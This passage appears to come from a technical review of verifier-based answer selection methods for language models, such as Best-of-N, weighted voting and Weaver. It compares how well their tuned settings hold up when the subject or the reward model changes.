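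| Weaver | A batch of new answers, about 1% labelled | Rules for discarding verifiers | Estimates new weights for each dataset |
| Separate checks | Repeatable checks | Thresholds | Real answers from one model on one dataset |
| Proof checker | A formal statement | None that affects accuracy | Does not depend on the generator |

A setting that depends on the top of the ranking is the most dangerous to reuse. If only 0.01% of the ranking is flawed on the workload used for tuning, the best N is about 100. If 5% is flawed on the next workload, the best of 100 has an average true reward of 0.006, compared with 0.45 for a single sample. The better the verifier looked during tuning, the larger the chosen N and the greater the possible loss. HedgeTune would need new true scores to find the new turning point.

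In Soft Best-of-N, the effect of λ also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If a new reward model spreads its scores over twice the range, the same λ favors high-scoring answers twice as strongly. Converting scores to percentiles removes this dependence on scale, but reward models can still differ in where their rankings go wrong.

InferenceTimePessimism should fail less severely, because β still limits how much selection can favour any answer. But if the verifier's typical error triples on a new subject, the last term of the guarantee becomes nine times as large and the best β triples. If β is left unchanged, selection relies too heavily on the scores.

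Caution has been tested more directly on a change of subject than the other remedies, with mixed results. On BIG-Bench Hard, the GSM8K predictor reduced the fall in accuracy from 15.6 points to 7.5, so hacking came back but did less damage. The best weighting on GSM8K was 80% penalty and 20% reward model, but on BIG-Bench Hard the penalty worked best without the reward model. The test did not change the generator, whose ordinary answers define what counts as unusual.

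The acceptance rule has the most encouraging evidence. Fadeeva and colleagues tried α = 1, 5, 10 and 20, and each value beat a majority vote of 25 on all five sets, even though both verifiers were trained on maths problems. The averages ranged from 59.5% to 63.1%, so a poor choice among these values lowered the average by at most 3.6 points. They give conflicting advice on α, recommending 10 to 20 as a default in one place but reporting in another that accuracy usually peaks at 3 to 5 on smaller samples and that the best value depends on the task. The rule also chose the wrong answer to the question about dictionary guide words because it relied on the PRM.

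Weighted voting has the longest track record on subjects its verifiers weren't trained on. It brought small gains in most of Zeng and colleagues' 14 subjects but lost about two points with Fadeeva and colleagues' Llama generator. It still requires choosing how to combine the step scores, and averaging them instead of taking the lowest reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 56.9%.

Weaver estimates its verifier weights again from each new dataset instead of carrying them over. It needs a batch of answers to similar questions to learn which verifiers to trust, so it suits a company with thousands of such questions but not someone with a single unusual one.
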